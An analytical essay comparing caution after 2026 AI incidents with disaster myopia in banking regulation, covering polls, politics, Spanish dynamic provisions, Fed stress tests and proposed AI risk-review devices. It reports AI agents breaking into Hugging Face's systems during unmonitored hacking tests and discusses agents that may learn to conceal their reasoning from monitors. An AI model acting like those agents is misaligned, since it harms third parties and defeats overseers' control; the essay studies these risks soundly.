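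Fading memory is unlikely to explain why OpenAI relaxed its rules for adults, since the lawsuit was still in progress and the deaths were still in the news. Users' complaints and competition are better explanations, because people who find one chatbot too restrictive can easily switch to another. Altman's explanation was partly commercial and partly about new evidence, and both parts may be true. OpenAI was also making the service stricter for teenagers at the same time. If it had first restricted everyone because it could not tell who was vulnerable, narrower restrictions could reduce the burden on other users without increasing the danger.

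OpenAI published its main evidence only on October 27, two weeks after the announcement. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, those percentages came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. In OpenAI's tests, its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers across several kinds of mental-health conversation. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that the company should prove it had fixed the problems instead of asking the public to take its word.

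The evidence supports a claim that ChatGPT had improved, but not that the serious problems were under control, because a large reduction in a common failure can still leave many cases. If a model had responded badly to 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, an 80% reduction would still leave 24,000 of them with a bad response each week. Altman claimed more than this evidence justified, whether he was too optimistic or was promoting a product.

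This case is also a weak test of disaster myopia, because OpenAI could see possible mental-health emergencies every day. With that many cases, a company can measure how often its safeguards fail and adjust them without waiting for another lawsuit. OpenAI does not have a comparable number of cases of break-ins by its own agents.

### No long calm to observe

By early December 2026, two months had passed since the end of OpenAI's second pause. The rise in flood insurance after a disaster took five to nine years to disappear in the studies by Choi and colleagues and by Gallagher. NASA set its first big savings target for the Shuttle more than two years after flights resumed. If AI companies' caution faded ten times as fast as the homeowners' did, it would still take six to eleven months to disappear. No quiet period of that length has followed the 2026 incidents, so it is too early to tell whether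 OpenAI and Anthropic would grow complacent in one.

The months before July 2026 are not a good substitute. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each new release after February, but left its hacking tests unmonitored during the same months. It had also taken extra precautions over biology in June 2025, when its tests suggested that its models were approaching a dangerous level of ability. A general decline in caution would have affected the safeguards as well as the monitoring. It seems more likely that OpenAI paid attention to the dangers its framework named, chiefly misuse by customers, and gave less thought to what its models might do during a test.

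The possible causes also occurred close together. The break-in brought OpenAI both new evidence about its models and bad publicity within the same week, and the Astra results followed less than three weeks later. To separate the effects of new evidence from those of publicity, researchers would need accidents that stayed private, or widely reported ones from which the companies learned nothing new. Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap is closest to the first kind, since the company changed its rating after finding the fault itself. But Anthropic published the change in the same report as its response to the summer's incidents, when it was already under scrutiny.

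The two companies are also not independent cases. They compete for the same customers, follow each other's disclosures and went through the same summer of bad news. Most of the record also comes from what they chose to publish. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the break-in but allowed them to examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period excludes the late-May warning, which was the earliest sign of trouble, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff responded to it.

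## Polls, forecasts and political reactions to AI incidents

Polls and elections don't depend on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish about their own caution. They provide evidence about three things that can change independently: people's attention to AI risk (how much they notice it and how they rank it against other problems), how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much they support action such as slower development or compulsory safety standards. Someone can want AI companies to meet safety standards without thinking a catastrophe is likely, or can think one is likely and still base their vote on grocery prices.

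### Attention

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. In the magazine's discussion of public opinion on AI, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make people care.

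OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in on July 21, but the best-documented surge of attention came seven weeks later. In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that his post on X had over 110 million views by September 9. Without a comparable figure for July, we can't tell how much more attention the resignation received than the break-in.

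If the warning did attract more attention than the accident, the public behaved a little like the homeowners who bought flood insurance because of television coverage of floods elsewhere. But Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an insider's warning is itself evidence, so people who became more worried after reading it were not necessarily overreacting.

AI still did not become one of the main issues in national politics. Just before the November midterm elections, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI could have risen well above 6% and still not come near the top of that list.

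### Fear of AI before and after the summer

To measure a change in fear, pollsters have to ask similar groups of people the same question at different times. The polling company YouGov, for example, asks people how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. The first two results below come from YouGov (2023). The third comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey with almost the same wording.

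| Date | US adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error alone, which is about three points for the smallest survey. It looks like disaster myopia, since concern fell over a period without an AI catastrophe. People may also have relaxed because they had started using chatbots and found them harmless. Another poll from April 2023 is evidence against this. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. However, the early users may just have followed AI news more closely.

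By September 2026, worry about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the rise came only from learning about the technology, conservatives would probably have become more worried too. The two groups may have heard different news or taken their views from politicians they trust. The comparison covers about three years, so liberals could have become more worried long before July 2026.

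The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, "little changed" from March. The March poll had already found that views of AI were getting worse.

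This suggests that the summer's events did not change people's general opinion of AI much. The result is a poor test of whether they feared a catastrophe more, because someone can read about agents breaking into a company's systems and still expect AI to be useful at work. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, but no earlier result for that question is available. The 73% can't be compared directly with YouGov's 36% from 2024, because YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" it, which is much easier to agree with.

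Other polls suggest that some kinds of worry increased. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of September 18–21. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing concern in Britain that month, after a week of public warnings about AI.

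Annual surveys can't date such a rise precisely. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. This fall and rise resemble the pattern Herring drew, but Quinnipiac's March results show that opinion was already becoming more negative before the break-in.

A poll's publication date can also mislead. Pew Research Center (2026) published findings on August 18 about young Americans' growing wariness of AI, but surveyed people between June 22 and 28. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 people the same core questions about AI in February and March, and again asked about 1,300 in June and July. A third round this winter would be more useful than most polls taken in September, because it could be compared with two earlier results.

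Even a perfect series of polls could not isolate the effect of the break-in. Between July 21 and September 20, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents, both companies paused some of their training, OpenAI gave a new model its highest rating for hacking ability, Coxon resigned, and President Trump dismissed fears of extinction. Most of the September polls took place after nearly all of this had happened.

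### Stated probabilities

Polls about concern over AI reveal little about how likely people think a catastrophe is. A person has good reason to be very concerned whether they think the chance of AI killing everyone is 1% or 50%. An incident could therefore raise someone's estimate from 1% to 50% without changing their answer to the poll.

Even when polls ask how likely a catastrophe is, the answers may not show what probability people assign to it. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same about nuclear weapons and 25% about an alien invasion. Many of these people probably meant that they could imagine the event, not that they would bet on it. A poll in mid-September 2026, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds saw at least a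 moderate risk, but "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and publicly supported Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has given a figure of 10% to 20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If Hinton is right, a move from 10% to 15% after an incident would mean very little. Hubinger's figure also can't show whether the summer changed Hubinger's mind without an earlier estimate for the same period and outcome.

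A survey of many experts would depend less on individual guesses. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey with 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, though a larger group mentioned the control of future advanced systems. The question measures priorities, so a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. It was also a single survey, so it shows no trend.

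Forecasting platforms, where people post and revise numerical predictions, are better suited to the problem. A fair test would compare the same people's forecasts on an identically worded question in early July, mid-September and December 2026. If their estimates jumped in September and fell back by December without any new evidence, that would suggest overcorrection. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, an expert survey covering both before and after the summer, or a study of search traffic or news coverage over the same months.

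### Support for action

Most Americans supported restraint after the summer's events. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

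Much of this support existed before the incidents. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, while 16% expected them to be positive. In a poll of May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was developing too fast and only 2% thought it too slow. The break-in came later, so it can't have created this majority, but it may have strengthened some people's views.

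Fear of runaway AI is only one reason for wanting restraint. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust those leaders have a reason to want outside standards even if no AI agent has ever escaped from a test.

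None of these questions asked people to give up anything. Voters might be less keen on safety standards that delayed a medical treatment or raised the price of a service they use, so 86% is probably an upper limit on support for a particular law.

### How commentators revised their views

Specialists' detailed published arguments show more clearly than a poll what changed in their thinking. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI is a "normal technology", whose dangers society can manage much as it managed those of earlier inventions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted on September 14 that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, before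 a model's public release, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

They kept the rest of their framework. They thought the companies had neglected known methods of controlling agents that would have prevented the break-in. They also thought the events supported their "continuity hypothesis", since the agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. On this account, society gets a warning before the danger becomes severe.

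Kapoor and Narayanan write that many AI safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment in the same events. These researchers expect agents to learn to conceal their reasoning, which would make later incidents more common and more damaging. Cybersecurity specialists mostly saw companies failing to follow ordinary security practice.

They can all reasonably feel that the break-in fitted their view, because they could all have expected something like it. Suppose a reader gives the safety researchers and Kapoor and Narayanan equal odds of being right, and thinks a break-in like this was 80% likely by mid-2026 if the safety researchers are right and 60% likely if Kapoor and Narayanan are. The break-in should then raise the reader's confidence in the safety researchers only from 50% to 57%.

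The break-in is much stronger evidence about the companies. If a careful company had a 5% chance of such a break-in and a careless one had a 50% chance, a reader who started with equal odds should now be 91% confident that the company was careless. Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views in roughly this way, changing their minds most where the evidence was strongest. They gave up an important assumption, because AI is harder to manage if companies won't take basic precautions. That weakens the possible objection that a framework can survive anything if its supporters give up only the assumptions around it. They now want standards for how AI companies are run and legal liability for what the companies' agents do.

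Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for continuity is weaker than it looks. An agent that concealed its actions well would not appear in the public record, so known incidents will tend to involve clumsy agents even if skilful ones exist. A better test will be whether incidents at companies that have invested heavily in control become harder to detect and more harmful. The safety researchers expect they will, while Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

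### Washington in the autumn

President Trump's public position on AI risk shifted several times in just over nine weeks. On September 14, when the extinction debate was most visible, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On October 4, he set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

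Trump was most dismissive in September, and by November he accepted that there was something to manage, though he still rejected strong rules. A panicking government would have been strictest in September and relaxed later. Trump's stated objection in November was mainly that regulation would hurt the US in its race with China. He and his critics could still disagree about what to do even if they agreed about the danger.

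Public opinion gave Trump some reason to soften his tone. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 73% said safety mattered more to them than innovation, but 42% were unsure about his AI policy, which left him room to lead them in either direction. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that a New York Times/Siena poll had found voters slightly more inclined to trust Republicans than Democrats with AI, so the issue was not clearly hurting his party.

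Members of Congress proposed much stronger measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Legislators often begin with a broad bill and then look for a part that can pass, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that alarm was fading. Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban in early December (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

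The midterm elections changed the prospects for legislation more than any of these statements did. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such legislation would still need Trump's signature.

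So far this looks more like ordinary politics than a spike of fear that then fades. The parties disagreed about regulation, the president adjusted his language around an election, and new laws became more likely largely because a different party won. If Congress passes a strict AI law in 2027, it may look like a delayed reaction to the summer's incidents, even though voters chose those legislators with the economy and the war in mind. No federal law of that kind exists yet, but Coffee's account of financial regulation predicts that companies would lobby to weaken one once the public stopped paying attention.

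## Financial rules meant to keep caution steady, and how they performed

Since the 1980s, bank regulators have tried to write rules that keep working after bankers, politicians and the public have stopped thinking about the last crisis. Some have been through both a boom and a bust, so there is evidence about how well they worked and whether they survived the calm years.

### Supervisors in good times

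Bank supervisors traditionally check a bank's present condition: whether its borrowers are paying, and whether it has enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank can easily pass this check even if a rare shock would ruin it. Guttentag and Herring wrote in 1986 that supervisors would struggle to restrain such a bank, because reasonable people could disagree about how likely the shock was. Supervisors also doubted that they had the competence or legal authority to limit a bank's exposures, and they were likely to share in optimism when it was widespread.

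Even a supervisor who sees the danger has little power in a boom. As Herring points out, a highly profitable bank with few losses is very hard to constrain. Supervisors' influence grows sharply in a crisis, and they then press banks to build up protection against future losses. By then the pressure can make banks cut their lending further, so supervision follows the same cycle as the banks.

US agencies responded to the growth of foreign lending with a method that Guttentag and Herring call "measure and confront". They set a single definition of a bank's exposure to a foreign country. Each bank had to know how its exposures compared with those of other banks as a group, have an adequate system for making decisions about its own exposures, and tell its directors about any that exceeded a set level. The agencies did not limit how much a bank could lend.

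This approach could help a bank that had drifted into a large exposure because its loan officers, senior managers and directors were not talking to one another. It could do much less for a bank whose directors saw the figures and thought the loans were safe. The agencies also adopted it late, only after exposures had become very high. Supervisors of savings and loan associations, which specialised in home loans, were late too. Rising interest rates brought the industry close to insolvency between 1978 and 1981, but its federal supervisor began developing a measure-and-confront approach to interest rates only in 1984.

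Regulators also required banks to hold more capital, but again mostly after the event. They introduced extra requirements for foreign loans only after the debt crisis began, and applied them mainly to countries that were already having trouble paying. Banks found ways to comply without becoming better able to bear losses. In 1985, for example, many US banks sold their headquarters buildings. A building could be worth far more than its value in the bank's accounts, so selling it produced an accounting profit that raised the bank's reported capital.

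Guttentag and Herring still thought supervisors were better placed than banks to resist disaster myopia, provided they organised their work around it. They wanted supervisors to set explicit procedures for identifying possible shocks, and firm limits on exposures, before any shock occurred.

### Spain's automatic reserve

Spain came closest to a rule of this kind. In the late 1990s, lending there was growing fast, and competition had led banks to charge too little for the risk on some loans. The Banco de España, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, had tried and failed to persuade banks to be more careful. Few loans were going bad at the time, so banks were setting aside very little of their profits as provisions, which are funds to cover losses on loans. According to Saurina, in *Loan loss provisions in Spain. A working macroprudential tool*, Spanish banks in 1999 had the lowest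 provisions relative to their loans in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

In July 2000, the Banco de España introduced what became known as dynamic provisions. It could do so because it had legal authority over banks' accounting rules. On top of the specific provisions that banks already made for particular bad loans, each bank now had to make a general provision according to a formula. In the version used from 2005, it was

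general provision = α × (change in loans) + β × (total loans) − (specific provisions)

Here α is an estimate of the losses hidden in loans that still look healthy, and β is the average yearly cost of bad loans over a past lending cycle. In a good year, specific provisions are below that average, so the result is positive and the bank adds to a fund. The bank draws on the fund in bad years, when the result is negative.

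The Banco de España set higher values for riskier loans. For ordinary business loans, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%. Suppose a bank makes only these loans and already has €10 million in its fund. In the good year its loans grow from €900 million to €1,000 million, and in the bad year they stay the same.

| € million | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Specific provisions | 2 | 15 |
| General provision | 1.8 + 6.5 − 2 = 6.3 | 0 + 6.5 − 15 = −8.5 |
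| Fund at the end of the year | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| Total taken from profits | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Without the rule, the bank would have deducted €2 million from its profits in the good year and €15 million in the bad one. Under the rule, the bank subtracts from its general provision whatever it adds in specific provisions, so it deducts roughly the average cost of bad loans every year, however safe its managers feel.

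The cancelling works only while the fund has money. If the bad loans had cost €30 million, the formula would have required withdrawing €23.5 million from a fund that held only €16.3 million. The rules also capped the fund at 125% of α times total loans to stop it from growing indefinitely in a long boom.

In the crisis that began in 2008, losses far exceeded the general provisions Spanish banks had built up. Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, report that these provisions peaked at €25.8 billion across all Spanish banks at the end of 2007 and had fallen to €3.3 billion by the end of 2012. Over the same five years, specific provisions rose from €7.1 billion to €120.4 billion. The general provisions released equalled only about a fifth of that increase.

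Banks followed the rule, but it required them to set aside too little. In 2007 the fund was within 8% of its cap, so filling it completely would have added only about €2 billion. Herring's main criticism is that the Banco de España estimated the average cost of bad loans from the most recent lending cycle, and an estimate based on one cycle can be very wrong. The rule therefore prepared banks for a downturn like the previous one, but the next was much worse.

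Herring still admired the rule, chiefly because it was automatic, so supervisors did not have to argue with each bank during a boom about whether it would last. Herring thought it highly implausible that the provisions had made investors complacent about Spanish banks, as some had suggested, and more likely that they had reduced the damage but could not have allowed for losses on that scale. Trucharte and Saurina calculate that the banks that later needed rescuing had built up €7 billion under the rule, which reduced the cost to the public by the same amount. This saving assumes that the banks would have kept none of that money without the rule.

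### What the reserve did for borrowers

The best evidence on lending comes from *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017). The paper compares loans made to the same firm at the same time by banks that the rule affected differently, so healthier customers at banks with larger funds can't explain the differences in lending.

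In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased a bank's credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. An extra percentage point is large, however, compared with the average buffer of about 1.2% of a bank's assets. Banks typically differed by closer to a quarter of a point, which would mean about 2 points more credit. The employment estimate is less certain than the credit estimate, since the working paper that preceded the article, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), put it at 2.7 points.

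The rule did much less to restrain the boom. After it was introduced in 2000, banks that had to set aside more cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did. But firms found credit elsewhere, and three quarters later the total they could borrow had not discernibly fallen. Excluding those the rule treated as nearly riskless, Spanish banks' loans grew from €541 billion in 2000 to €1,730 billion in 2007. The subtitle of a later article, *Dynamic Provisioning*, is a question about whether the rule was "a buffer rather than a countercyclical tool". On this evidence it was mostly a buffer, which banks could draw on in the crisis but which did not stop them from lending too much beforehand.

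New international accounting standards prompted the Banco de España to loosen the rule slightly in 2005, though the timing, during the boom, also fits disaster myopia. Accountants had disliked the provisions from the start because they didn't want to vouch for losses that nobody could yet verify. The same push for common standards ended the scheme in 2016. Disaster myopia can hardly explain that, because Spain had recently been through its worst recession in more than 65 years.

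### A stress test that gets harder in good times

By then many regulators preferred stress tests, in which a supervisor estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and requires enough capital to survive it. The supervisor has to choose how bad the recession is. If supervisors based that choice only on what seemed plausible to them that year, the test would probably get easier the longer a boom lasted.

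The US Federal Reserve limits this danger with a guide to the harshest scenario, which it revised in the Federal Register (2019). Unemployment in the scenario normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points. If that would leave it below 10%, the scenario usually raises it to at least 10%, so the rise has to be larger when unemployment starts lower.

The three most recent tests show the effect. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's *2024 Stress Test Scenarios* (2024), Funds Society's *The Fed Will Subject 22 Banking Institutions to Its Stress Test* and a Federal Reserve announcement (2026). The last column shows what would have happened if the scenario had always used a 4-point rise, which the guide describes as typical.

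| Test | Unemployment at the start | Assumed rise (points) | Peak | Peak with a fixed 4-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7% | 6.3 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 2025 | about 4.1% | nearly 5.9 | 10% | about 8.1% |
| 2026 | about 4.5% | nearly 5.5 | 10% | about 8.5% |

The assumed rise in unemployment shrank by almost a percentage point in two years, but the peak stayed the same, so the smaller rise does not mean that the Federal Reserve was relaxing the test. With a fixed rise, the test would have been mildest in 2024, when unemployment was lowest.

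House prices have a similar guide, based on the ratio of prices to after-tax income per person. In the scenario, the ratio falls by 25% or to its lowest level after the 2008 crisis, whichever is the bigger drop. If that low point was 75 and a boom has taken the ratio to 120, the ratio falls by 37.5%. If the ratio is 80, the 25% minimum applies. The Federal Reserve wanted the guide to allow for falls larger than any in recent American history, because the next crisis might not resemble the last.

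The 2019 revision also addressed overcorrection. The Federal Reserve can now assume a rise in unemployment of less than 4 percentage points if unemployment is already high but the job market is improving, and banks have already taken most of their losses from the downturn. Otherwise the test could require banks to prepare for a second downturn just when the economy needed them to lend.

Several commenters on the revision complained that the method produced recessions worse than any since the Second World War. The Federal Reserve replied that its recent scenarios were plausible when compared with past recessions and financial crises at home and abroad. Such complaints are to be expected in a long calm, when any severe scenario looks far-fetched, but this one could still be right, because a rule that always assumes 10% unemployment would do so even if the economy had really become safer.

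Stress tests also lack the automatic release of money that the Spanish fund provided. They make a bank better able to withstand a shock, but the bank still has to meet its capital requirement afterward, which Herring notes leaves it under pressure to cut lending.

### A buffer that officials can release

The countercyclical capital buffer is meant to solve this problem. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, introduced it in 2010 as part of Basel III. National authorities can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. They normally give banks a year's notice of an increase, but can cut the requirement immediately. If a bank must hold £10 of capital for every £100 of risk-weighted loans, releasing £2 billion of buffer allows another £20 billion of such loans.

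Unlike the Spanish provisions, the buffer depends on officials' judgement. The main guide is the amount of credit in the economy compared with its long-term trend, but authorities don't have to follow it. They have to decide that a boom is dangerous while it is still popular, when Herring expects supervisors to have the least influence.

In the 2010s, many authorities left the buffer at or close to zero. The United States had still not raised it when the pandemic arrived in March 2020, so it had nothing to release. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero. The Bank of England cut the UK's from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. It said the cut could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

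Banks were reluctant to let their capital fall, even though regulators had allowed it. Most kept their capital well above the required level throughout 2020, and average capital ratios in Britain and the euro area rose. The Basel Committee later found that banks with little capital to spare above their buffers tended to lend less than banks with more, which suggests that they were protecting their buffers instead of using them. But governments were guaranteeing many loans, regulators had restricted dividends, and losses turned out smaller than feared. The pandemic therefore tested whether authorities would release the buffers, but not whether banks would draw on them in a crisis with heavy losses.

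Fear of how investors would react may have held banks back. Herring predicted in 2017 that markets would respond badly if a bank reduced its protection just as the danger was growing, and might even see a regulator's permission to do so as an act of desperation. Spain offers some support for this prediction. When banks there could no longer borrow easily from one another, investors wanted them to hold more capital, even if the rules allowed less. Jiménez and colleagues found in their working paper that a larger fund did less to support lending at banks with many bad loans, possibly because investors demanded more capital from those banks than regulators did.

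The pandemic also exposed a flaw in tying the buffer to credit booms, because a virus can cause a recession without one. More authorities now keep the buffer above zero in normal times, at what is called a positive neutral rate. The UK set its neutral rate at 2% and returned to it in July 2023. Spain introduced a buffer of 0.5% in October 2025, nine years after losing its dynamic provisions, and planned to raise it to 1% a year later.

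A positive neutral rate is less ambitious than the original design, since officials no longer need to recognise a boom to have capital to release. They only have to resist lowering the rate after a long calm. Banks have to hold the extra capital every year, which probably makes loans slightly more expensive, and in most years nobody will see a benefit.

### Dangers outside the rules

When regulators require some lenders to set aside more against losses, business can move to others. In Spain, some lending moved to banks that the rule affected less and to lenders it didn't cover. Herring thought that building reserves over the whole cycle made most sense for property lending, where decades can pass between crashes, but would be very difficult to arrange when many of the lenders were not banks.

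The problem has grown as investment funds have taken over more lending to companies. In December 2025, the Bank of England launched an exercise to explore how private markets, including these funds, would behave in a severe downturn. The exercise is close to the "measure and confront" approach, because it can reveal an exposure but does not limit it.

Rules can also miss a danger that regulators know about. In 1986, Guttentag and Herring complained that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to link capital requirements to the risk that a bank's lenders and depositors would suddenly withdraw their money. When the Federal Reserve revised its stress test scenarios in 2019, several commenters asked it to include a rise in the cost of short-term funding. The Fed agreed that the test did not cover this key risk, but put off the change for further research.

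In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the bank failed. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, much as they had hurt the savings and loan associations 40 years earlier. The bank had about $209 billion in assets but had not yet faced a Federal Reserve stress test. In 2018, Congress had raised the threshold for the strictest supervision, and the Federal Reserve then loosened its rules for banks of that size. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure concluded that lower standards and less assertive supervision had contributed.

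A stress test might not have caught the problem anyway. The recession scenarios of those years had low or falling interest rates, because rates usually fall in a recession. The Federal Reserve does add specific dangers to its scenarios, which have included an oil price shock and a sharp slowdown in China. One commenter in 2019 suggested a war with North Korea or the collapse of the Bitcoin market. Such additions make the test less rigid, but someone has to think of the danger first, and the threshold heuristic makes that less likely.

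### Loosening in 2025 and 2026

Authorities in the United States, Britain and the EU have recently loosened some bank rules or proposed to do so. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish the models behind the stress test for comment and to amend the scenario guide. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* explain that the new guide would make the scenario more transparent by narrowing the choices in its design.

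Publishing the models makes it easier for outsiders to find mistakes, and limiting officials' choices makes it harder for them to soften the scenario in good times. But banks that know exactly how the test works can arrange their business to pass it, as they did when they sold their headquarters. The 2026 scenario kept the 10% peak, so the countercyclical part of the design has not weakened so far. The number of banks tested rose from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026 because some smaller banks take the test only every other year, not because the rules became stricter.

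In a clearer case of loosening, US regulators in November 2025 reduced a requirement that the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, however safe. They argued that the requirement had discouraged banks from holding and trading US government bonds, which carry little risk of default.

In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital the banking system needs from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. Its reasons included better risk measurement and the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system. It kept the countercyclical buffer at 2%. Britain had also postponed the last part of Basel III until 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do and the effect on growth and competitiveness. The EU delayed its new rules on trading risks until the same year for similar reasons. The European Central Bank has proposed merging Europe's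 several layers of capital buffer into two, one of which authorities could release in a crisis.

These decisions came about 17 years after the worst of the financial crisis, roughly when one would expect them from disaster myopia. But the authorities did not justify them by saying that another crisis had become unlikely. The British and European delays fit a different warning, given by Guttentag and Herring in 1986, that no country could hold its banks to much stricter standards than its competitors without crippling those banks. Once one large country hesitates, others have a reason to wait even if their officials remember 2008 well. The Bank of England's lower benchmark may be a sound response to new evidence, or it may be an example of what Haldane described, a long calm in which complacency and rational updating look the same.

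## Ways to keep AI risk assessment steady between incidents

Bank regulators have been able to see how some of their rules performed through a whole boom and bust, but nobody has yet been able to do this for AI. Five measures might keep an organisation from becoming less cautious in a quiet period or too cautious after an accident. Most of the evidence about them comes from other industries.

| Device | Where people have tested it for years | Closest attempt in AI |
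|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating the risk on fixed dates | Bank stress tests | Regular risk reports, without published probabilities |
| Scoring near misses | US nuclear power | None published |
| A minimum level of safety work | The US Navy's submarines | A 2023 promise by OpenAI, which it reportedly broke, and its monitoring rules since August 2026 |
| Expiry dates and conditions for lifting a pause | Reviews of regulations in US states | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 |
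| Outside assessors and investigators | Aviation, banking and nuclear power | Small teams at Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2026 |

### Re-estimating on fixed dates

If a company reviews its risks only after accidents and before launches, the people doing the reviews will be frightened or in a hurry. The company could instead set review dates in advance, start every review from the same written base rate, and decide beforehand what evidence may change the estimate and by how much.

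The rules about evidence matter most, because after a quiet year it is easy to find comfortable reasons to lower an estimate. One rule could be that assessors adjust for time without a disaster only by the Bayesian formula, which lowers a 10% estimate to 9.1% after a quiet year. Another could be that a passed test lowers the estimate only if the assessors can say how often an unsafe model would pass it. Suppose they think a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that a sound model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 6.6%, and a failure raises it to 47%.

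Some AI risk reviews already follow a fixed schedule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to review their safety frameworks every year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews its framework at least once every 12 months.

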